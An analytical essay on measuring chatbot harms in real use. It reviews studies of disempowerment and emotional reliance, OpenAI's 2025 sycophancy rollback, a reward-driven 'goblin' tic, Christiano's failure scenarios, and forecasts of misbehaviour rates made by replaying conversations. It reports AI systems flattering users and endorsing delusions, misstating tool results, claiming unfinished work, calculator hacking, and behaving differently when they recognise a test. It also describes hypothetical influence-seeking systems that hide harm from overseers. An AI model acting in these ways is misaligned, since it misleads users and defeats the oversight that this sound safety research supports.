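The screening step, by contrast, causes an undercount. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential. If it missed the same share in ordinary traffic, the true number of such conversations would be about 13% higher than reported.

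A Claude model also judged the answers of other Claude models, and it may miss the same problems they do, such as by treating a flattering but doubtful reply as normal support. The validation partly addresses this by comparing the model's ratings with human ratings, but these came from only one person.

### Why potential is not harm

Sharma and colleagues illustrate disempowerment potential with a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so every consultation has the potential for disempowerment. Actual disempowerment depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

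The same is true of many flagged conversations. Someone who finds writing difficult may send a message that Claude drafted and mean every word. In one cluster rated moderate, users had Claude write whole news articles for social media. Readers might have reason to complain, but the users don't seem to have lost anything.

The researchers therefore also looked for signs that distortion had happened. For beliefs, they counted conversations in which users adopted a false belief or acted on one, for example by ending a relationship or sending a confrontational message. These made up 0.048% of the sample, or about 720 conversations. For actions, the main sign was regret, as when some users sent a message that Claude wrote and came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

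Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower bound, because most people who regret following advice don't return to tell the chatbot. This is plausible for actions, but false alarms could inflate the figures. The researchers could check these graders on only a handful of genuine cases.

The signs also don't establish that Claude was the cause. A user who thinks the neighbours are spying on him might have confronted them anyway. To estimate the effect of Claude's agreement, researchers would need to compare users like him with similar people who got a more sceptical reply. The logs don't provide a fair comparison, because Claude's reply depends partly on what the user says. Developers can replay logged messages through a different model, but this shows only how the reply would change, not what the user would have done next.

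### Better ratings and a rising trend

Claude users can rate a response thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, which suggests that these users hadn't noticed anything wrong. Conversations in which users had acted on Claude's advice and seemed to regret it were rated well below average.

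This fits the laboratory finding by Cheng and colleagues that people were more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot. But few users rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Users may also have given a flagged conversation a thumbs up for some other reason, such as a well-written letter.

High ratings would matter more if they fed into training. Developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people will like, then train the chatbot to score well with it. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select the highest-scoring answers. These were disempowering about as often as the full set. The preference model didn't strongly reward disempowering answers, but training with it wouldn't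 have eliminated them either.

Anthropic also keeps the rated conversations longer, so they go back further than the others. In a sample of more than 500,000 from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but a change of model alone should have produced a sudden jump rather than a rise over several months.

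Sharma and colleagues found that riskier topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics alone doesn't explain the increase. They could not rule out that users had become more willing to confide in Claude, or that more vulnerable people had started giving feedback.

Better models could even have raised the rate by drawing fewer complaints. Suppose that out of 1,000 rated conversations, 30 have disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about wrong answers or broken code. If a better model halves the complaints and nothing else changes, 800 rated conversations remain, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 3% to 3.75%, although the number is still 30. The trend is a good reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that Claude became more disempowering.

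### What single conversations leave out

Sharma and colleagues argue that small instances of disempowerment build on one another, since someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in situations shaped by it. They couldn't test this because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they rated 1.5 million conversations without knowing which ones came from the same person.

Rating each conversation separately affects the ratings themselves as well as what researchers can conclude from them. A severe rating for action distortion requires a user to hand over many decisions in several areas of life. Someone who asks about work, money and a marriage in one very long chat can meet that description, but someone who spreads the same questions across 60 chats probably can't, because each chat contains one reasonable request for advice. The study would count one severe case for the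 first user and 60 mild or harmless conversations for the second, even though both depend on Claude equally.

The study contains some evidence of build-up within a conversation. Most of the reality distortion clusters described conversations in which the distortion grew, with users adding new claims after each confirmation. For value judgments and actions, the usual pattern was stable. However, long conversations give a grader more chances to find something to flag, so conversations that escalated may be over-represented among the flagged ones.

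The restriction is at least partly a matter of policy. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. So the company can link conversations, but it permits this for catching abuse and didn't permit it for this research. There is a good case for that distinction, since a year of one person's conversations would reveal far more than any single chat. But the policy also prevented the largest study of disempowerment from measuring the form of disempowerment its authors seem most worried about.

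### Following the same users at OpenAI

OpenAI had already linked users' conversations on a smaller scale. In late 2024, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, studied emotional use of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. A model applied up to 25 labels to each of more than 3 million conversations, such as whether the user seemed lonely or whether ChatGPT used a pet name. (The paper also covers the four-week trial with MIT, which 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed.)

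The researchers attached the labels to internal user identifiers and stored no text, so they could see that a user's share of conversations with signs of loneliness had risen, but not what the user had said. With a similar method, Sharma and colleagues could have checked whether the same people kept having flagged conversations.

OpenAI built a group of heavy users by adding anyone who ranked among a day's top 1,000 senders of voice messages. It followed the roughly 6,000 who spoke mainly English for up to three months. Most of them rarely or never triggered a given label, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. In the top tenth, the labels appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

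To measure change, the researchers calculated the share of each user's conversations that triggered a label each day and fitted a straight line through the daily shares. They did this for the roughly half of users who had at least 14 days of use. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, and a few sloped upwards.

Some of those upward slopes are probably chance. Suppose a user has one conversation a day for 14 days, and each conversation has the same 20% probability of triggering a label. The fitted line should be flat, but the typical random error in its change from the first day to the last is about 34 percentage points. With ten conversations a day, the error is still about 11 points. Among thousands of users, a fair number would seem to be changing quickly in one direction or the other even if nobody was.

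The downward slopes may have arisen because people entered the study on a day of exceptionally heavy use. If they were also more emotional than usual that day, perhaps because of a breakup, their later conversations would tend to look calmer whatever ChatGPT did. Phang and colleagues note that they knew too little about users' lives to separate the model's effect from that of outside events.

They also surveyed users and received 4,076 responses. For about 400 heavy users, they could compare the answers with the labels, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the labels more often. This supports using the labels as a rough measure of emotional use. Because they surveyed users only once, they couldn't tell whether people's feelings or beliefs had changed. Repeating the survey and linking it to the labels would create a panel with a direct record of exposure. Existing panels lack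 this record because they ask people to estimate their own use.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that, in a given week, about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

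OpenAI's rates depend heavily on whether it counts users or messages. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.07% of users but only about 0.01% of messages, because a person in crisis may also send hundreds of ordinary messages in the same week. Neither figure is directly comparable to the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found, which is a share of conversations.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 0.15% of users talk about suicide every week, the yearly figure is 0.15%. If they are different people each week and the user base stays constant, it is 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. A small group would need sustained help in the first case, while a very large group would need brief help in the second. OpenAI would have to link users' conversations across weeks to know which case is closer to the truth.

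None of these figures measures harm from ChatGPT. People have suicidal thoughts and psychotic episodes without chatbots, and someone in distress may be safer because they talked to one. OpenAI also warned that when a behaviour is this rare, small changes in how it is measured can change the estimate a lot. The same caution applies to comparing figures from different years.

### Users' messages after a new model

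Researchers can look for homogenization in logs without following individuals. In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model of belief lock-in, users and an AI system learn from each other. The team looked for signs of this loop in WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat's creators offered free access to ChatGPT through a website to users who agreed to let them publish the transcripts.

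Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of ideas in the conversations over time and looked for changes when OpenAI released new versions of its models. They found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after releases. Their theory predicts this if each new model has learned its users' views and repeats them back.

The finding concerns what people bring to a chatbot, while most homogenization research concerns what they produce with its help. However, a new version can also change who visits a free website. Tamkin and colleagues noticed many requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat. If a new version attracted more people who paste in the same template for these requests, diversity would fall even though no individual's ideas had narrowed.

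Comparing the same users before and after a release would help separate these explanations. WildChat allows this to some extent because it includes scrambled versions of users' internet addresses, although people share addresses and change them. Even a drop within individuals wouldn't prove that the AI had narrowed anyone's beliefs, because people may learn which requests a new model handles well and make more of those.

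### How outsiders can get data

Public collections such as WildChat are the easiest source. Researchers can read the text, and anyone can check the results. But the users are unusual. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection, comes from a website for comparing chatbots, and Tamkin and colleagues found that it contains many conversations that test what models can do. People who know that strangers will read their chats are also unlikely to discuss private problems such as a failing marriage.

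Donated histories are better suited to studying belief drift. Users can download their ChatGPT conversations and give them to researchers, who can then interview the donors or have them fill in questionnaires. Mehta and colleagues analysed the delusional episodes of 19 people this way, and complete histories like theirs can show how a delusional spiral develops. The main weakness is that people usually donate because something has happened to them, so donated chats can't show how common these spirals are.

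Developers can also run studies for outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups from Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group chose its own questions, and Anthropic ran Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, on about 250,000 conversations for each group and released the aggregate results. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

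The arrangement gives outsiders real usage data but not full independence, because Anthropic collected the data and manually reviewed every cluster before handing it over. Anthropic also drew a separate sample from a short period for each group, so the data are poorly suited to studying gradual change in one person.

Another Anthropic programme comes closer to that. Participants in its automated research interviews agree to let Anthropic combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude and compare their answers across interviews. With enough participants, this could show whether changes in people's views accompany changes in their use of Claude. Participants would be volunteers, and Anthropic would decide which outsiders saw the data.

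European law may soon give researchers a right to data that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on large online services. It was the first AI chatbot to come under the act, according to Schumacher (2026), in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*. The designation brings two rights of access, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain:

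- Researchers who pass an official vetting process can request internal data for studies of systemic risks, which include risks to minors and to mental well-being.
- Other researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can collect whatever is publicly accessible on the service.

Neither right applies to ChatGPT yet. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the services have until January 2027 to comply, so as of early December 2026 researchers still depend on public data, donations and voluntary programmes. The second right will probably help little in studying conversations, since almost all of them are private.

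The first could be much more useful, but it may not extend to ordinary chats. The Commission classified ChatGPT by its search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU, well above the threshold of 45 million. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the decision as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function, because OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", but they consider the question open.

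The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using the vetted route to study AI output, investigating whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites. That study concerns clicks, which are much less sensitive than conversations. A request to follow individual ChatGPT users for a year would raise the same privacy objection that limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts. Researchers would have a better chance of getting access if they asked for labels linked to scrambled identifiers, as OpenAI produced for its own study, without requesting the conversation text.

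## Two reports of model faults that no single answer revealed

Developers can compare their conversation logs with their training records, which outside researchers don't have. OpenAI has published accounts of two faults that spread through ChatGPT's answers, excessive flattery in 2025 and frequent use of the word "goblin", and it traced both to training. These accounts resemble medical case reports, which describe single patients in detail. A case report can suggest how an illness develops, but not how common it is.

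### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then at more length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

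Some of the answers were plainly bad on their own. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth". But praise for a business plan is acceptable by itself, and becomes a fault only if the model praises nearly every plan. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the update was also a diffuse alignment failure.

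During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals to score a model's answers. The April update added fresher data, changes to memory, and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering one 0.5 points ahead. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer gets the higher total when

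0.5w > 0.3(1 − w),

that is, when w is above 0.375. With a weight of 0.35, training discourages flattery, and with a weight of 0.4 it encourages it.

OpenAI published no weights and called its explanation an early assessment. Neither post describes retraining the model without the new signal, which would have been the most direct test. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary, criticizes OpenAI for explaining why it should have caught the problem but giving little detail about how the problem arose.

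### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that could delay a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with other users'. The people who tried the new version liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were more likely to come back to it daily.

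This was weak evidence that the model had improved, because the A/B test measured roughly what the new reward signal had trained the model to achieve. A model can earn more approval by being more useful or by flattering people, and the test couldn't distinguish the two. Cheng and colleagues' experiments and the ratings of flagged Claude conversations also showed that users liked sycophantic answers.

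Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a somewhat different account, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. Either way, people who had spent a lot of time with the model sensed a problem that did not show up in the scores, and OpenAI released it anyway. A tester who has talked to several versions can notice that compliments have become more frequent, which a user can't tell from rating a single conversation.

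### Two days to notice, or more than a month

OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

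Users probably found what the A/B test had missed so quickly partly because there were so many of them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If one in 10,000 complained publicly, that would be 50,000 complaints, while an A/B test with 100,000 people would produce ten. People who post their answers online can also discover that the model calls everyone else a genius too. The commentary quotes the AI researcher Connor Leahy, who said that after the update he received at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" a day as usual. He called this purely anecdotal, but no single sender could have counted these messages.

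But the two days are misleading, because OpenAI's leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody ever had. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

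A/B tests also have a weakness unrelated to thumbs-up ratings, because they compare a new version only with the current one. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and if each had added a little flattery, every comparison would have shown only a small change. To see the whole change, OpenAI would have had to compare the version after the fifth update with the original.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

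OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone else to verify them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes a more direct remedy. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was less prevalent with the main model than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

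The figures from real traffic are more convincing because they come from a random sample of answers. But OpenAI gave only relative changes, so a fall of 69% could be from 10% of answers to 3.1% or from 1% to 0.31%. Also, if OpenAI measured the improvement with a grader similar to the one used in training, the model may have learned to avoid the flattery that graders recognise while keeping subtler kinds.

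*GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* makes the broader objection that OpenAI tests for particular faults and so misses any it hasn't thought of. A sycophancy test can't detect a different, unexpected habit, which is one reason developers also try to forecast misbehaviour before release. Hardly anyone would have thought to test for the next well-documented habit in OpenAI's models.

### Following the goblins back to a reward

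After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked that the check include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes what followed.

OpenAI first counted the words and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. It doesn't give the underlying rates. If "goblin" had gone from 1 answer in 10,000 to 2.75, a study would need about 96,000 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. OpenAI can easily collect that many, but it is far more than any user will ever read. The prevalence didn't look especially alarming, and the habit came back stronger a few months later.

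With GPT-5.4, creature words became more common still, and this time OpenAI split the traffic by setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options, called Nerdy, told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, goblins were therefore

(0.667 / 0.025) ÷ (0.333 / 0.975) ≈ 78

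times as frequent with the setting as without it.

A gap this large shows where to look for the cause but doesn't identify it. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may play more fantasy games and ask about goblins themselves. The instruction to be playful might also lead any model to use creature metaphors, whatever its training.

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to audit the rewards by comparing answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, tending to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Because both answers responded to the same task, users' taste in games can't explain the difference.

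The strength of this evidence depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI doesn't report. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. A reward with no preference would produce a result at least that high about 1.3% of the time, and more often if OpenAI checked several signals and picked out the most striking. With hundreds of datasets, chance could not plausibly explain the result.

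The audit also doesn't show whether the reward favoured mentions of goblins themselves. Answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful throughout, and OpenAI wanted to reward playfulness. Changing "little goblin" to "little problem" in one answer and scoring both versions would separate the two effects. The distinction matters less for tracing the habit, since training would make goblins more common either way.

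The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it couldn't directly explain goblin mentions in other responses. To test for transfer, OpenAI tracked the mention rates during training with and without those instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. If the rate tripled from 2% to 6% with the instructions, for example, it might have tripled from 0.02% to 0.06% without them. The second rise is much smaller, but it would apply across 39 times as many responses.

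Transfer would make the two rates rise together, but so could some other change in the same training. Training a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer, and that caution seems right.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread the habit further. Developers reuse some of the answers a model writes during training as examples for it to imitate later. If the rewarded answers mention goblins, the examples will too, and the model becomes more likely to write about goblins. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

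GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without that setting. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. The increase therefore doesn't establish that the habit continued after its cause was removed.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which tells the model never to mention such creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Such an instruction suppresses the words without removing the tendency to use them, and OpenAI published a command that brings the goblins back for users who want them.

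### Why a word is easier to count than flattery

| | Flattery in GPT-4o | Goblins |
|---|---|---|
| First signs | Emails in March 2025, then testers' unease | Complaints about overfamiliarity in November 2025 |
| Time to a first remedy | Two days after the full release | About four months after the launch of GPT-5.1 |
| Measurement | None before release, later a sycophancy score | Counts of particular words |
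| Evidence for the cause | A short list of recent changes | Rewards for different answers to the same task |

OpenAI took longer to trace the goblins than the flattery, mainly because there was little reason to hurry. The flattery also had an obvious likely cause, since it became extreme with one update and OpenAI knew what that update had changed. But once OpenAI investigated the goblins seriously, it found much better evidence of their cause than it had for the flattery, largely because it could search for a specific word.

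Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, distinguish how often a pattern occurs from how often its use is unwarranted. A word search can count uses of "goblin", though the frogs show that someone should still check the context. A word search is of little use for measuring flattery. "That's a great idea" may be true, so a grader has to judge whether the idea deserved the praise.

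Mistakes in that judgment can hide a change. Suppose the share of answers with unwarranted flattery rises from 5% to 8%, an increase of 60%. A grader that catches 80% of these answers but also wrongly flags 10% of the others would show a rise from 13.5% to 15.6%, an increase of only 16%. An exact word search would show the full 60% increase.

OpenAI could also run the same search for "goblin" at every stage, in users' conversations, in the answers it had rewarded and in the examples for the next model, and be sure it was counting the same thing each time. Flattery scores are harder to compare. Wu and colleagues cite an Anthropic audit with roughly 4,000 automated investigations per model, in which Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77 on a sycophancy scale from 1 to 10. They point out that these averages are not percentages of everyday conversations.

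Counting favourite phrases of praise wouldn't solve the problem, because a model can drop "great question" and still endorse a false belief.

### What complaints can and can't detect

Users' complaints led to the goblin investigation and the end of the April update. But complaints can be slow to reveal a fault that affects people unevenly, as two incidents at Anthropic show. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that sent 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers from 5 August 2025. Users began reporting worse answers early that month, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August, by which time two more bugs were appearing.

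Anthropic's tests didn't capture the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Even if the misrouted answers had scored 20 points lower on some test, the average score would have fallen by only 0.16 points. Some users were affected much more than that average suggests, because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

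In the spring of 2026, three separate changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, worse at different times and for different users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. One change, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the harm by removing lines from the instructions and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Like OpenAI's split by personality, this method isolates one setting at a time, and it requires access that the users who complain don't have.

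Developers can also look for dissatisfaction that users never report. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI has models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood is getting worse, and then judge whether ChatGPT caused it. The conversations found this way were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of help, which was fine each time by itself, instead of doing the obvious next thing.

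This method can find faults that nobody anticipated, but only those that annoy or upset people. Flattery often pleases them, so the method would probably have missed many conversations from the April update. Searching instead for users whose mood improved would mostly return good answers. Complaints have the same limitation, because the people ChatGPT flattered most successfully had the least reason to complain.

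Even an annoying habit has to be conspicuous to be noticed. "Goblin" is a rare and funny word, and a researcher happened to remember seeing it. If a reward slightly favoured "perhaps", or optimism about business plans, the habit could spread through training in the same way without anyone noticing. OpenAI could compare the whole vocabulary of successive models to find unusual words without waiting for complaints, much as Juzek compared a model's words with journalists'. This comparison would still miss an attitude that has no fixed vocabulary.

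The published cases are also a selection. OpenAI explained the flattery after users protested. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI explained the goblins after people found the instruction in Codex and started talking about it. Habits that only OpenAI's staff noticed may never have led to a post. Neither report gives the total number of such habits ChatGPT has had, so readers can't tell whether these are the only ones or two of many.

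## Estimating how often a model misbehaves before and after release

OpenAI restored an earlier version of ChatGPT within days of recognising that its April 2025 update had made the model too flattering. Developers can rely less on this kind of correction when a model does more damage before they act, or when nobody recognises the fault. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed both conditions in two essays before chatbots were widely used.

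### Correcting average behaviour

Christiano's *low stakes alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If users start asking new kinds of questions and the answers get worse, developers can train on those questions, and the bad answers given in the meantime do little harm.

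The essay also states this formally. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the final outcome, k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always behaves as intended, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T.

If T grows a hundredfold, this limit grows only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove such limits for simple learning problems, and Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

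The argument assumes that the training objective scores each decision correctly. If it scores flattery slightly too high, more data will teach the model to flatter more reliably, and the total loss will grow in proportion to T, however little harm each compliment does. Christiano accepts that low stakes do not guarantee safety, because the world could still "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand".

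His earlier essay, *What failure looks like* (2019), describes how that might happen. Some goals are easy to measure, such as persuading someone or reducing reported crime, while others are hard, such as helping someone work out what is true or actually preventing crime. Machine learning makes people better at pursuing whatever they can measure. A police force that used it to reduce complaints might suppress them. People would notice the first such problems and choose better measures. But as the systems grew more complex, people would need AI for that job too, and the AI would pursue measurable goals of its own. Christiano thinks there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

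In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman doubts that such a middle state would last. He argues that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose control almost completely. This is a good objection to the essay as a long-range forecast. But the first outcome depends on people being able to tell that their AI is only fairly well aligned, and for that they need to measure its average behaviour. The essay also considers systems that seek influence and look harmless while gaining it. Such a system might deliberately spread harm across many outputs that look acceptable.

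### Replaying conversations through an unreleased model

Developers would prefer to measure average behaviour before release, which tests built from deliberately difficult prompts can't do. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses real conversations instead:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages to the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
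2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a model grader check every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour, and freeze the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real replies and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, all of them versions that reason before answering. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or encouraging users to depend on ChatGPT emotionally. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as claiming to have finished work the model hasn't done. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attachments and users who don't let OpenAI train on their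 chats.

GPT-5.4 was the main test because the researchers had applied the method to earlier releases only in retrospect. They publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

Replay also reduces the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those in each group of conventional tests.

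### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual pre-release test consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the 20 categories, so the three releases after GPT-5 provide 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the usual test did so in seven (54%). Across all 27, the gap was smaller, with replay correct in 20 (74%) and the usual test in 16 (59%).

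The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five cases. Three concern extremism, where the difficult prompts drew almost no bad answers from any model and so predicted no change. The other two concern help with violent crime. These cases are good evidence that a fixed set of difficult prompts can stop distinguishing between models, but there are too few of them to show how large replay's advantage is in general.

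A simpler forecast assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Replay was closer than this forecast to GPT-5.4's actual rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was not significantly better overall on the statistical test the team had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). Many of the rates had hardly changed, which makes the simpler forecast hard to improve on. Replay was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those categories matter most, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which ones they will be.

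The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting information as true despite signs in its reasoning that it isn't | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
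| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser to do a sum but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of about three. The forecast for emotional reliance was also too low, by a factor of three. Of the behaviours in the table, emotional reliance is the closest to the harms that researchers study in long trials of chatbot use. A developer who relied on the forecast would have expected it to become slightly less common, but it more than doubled.

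Most forecasts were much more accurate than these. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases.

Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 to find out where the errors came from. Any difference between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that its replay software differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users, and has since addressed the problem. Another blind forecast would test whether the fix was enough.

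The team also reports that, after seeing the outcomes, it found two mistakes in its analysis, both of which had favoured replay. Correcting them weakened the evidence that replay estimates rates better than the difficult prompts do, from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047.

After release, the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI was changing its instructions to the models during those periods, and users' habits may have changed as well. Someone who compares two models' average rates in real traffic could therefore wrongly attribute a change to the new model. Replaying the same conversations through both models avoids this problem.

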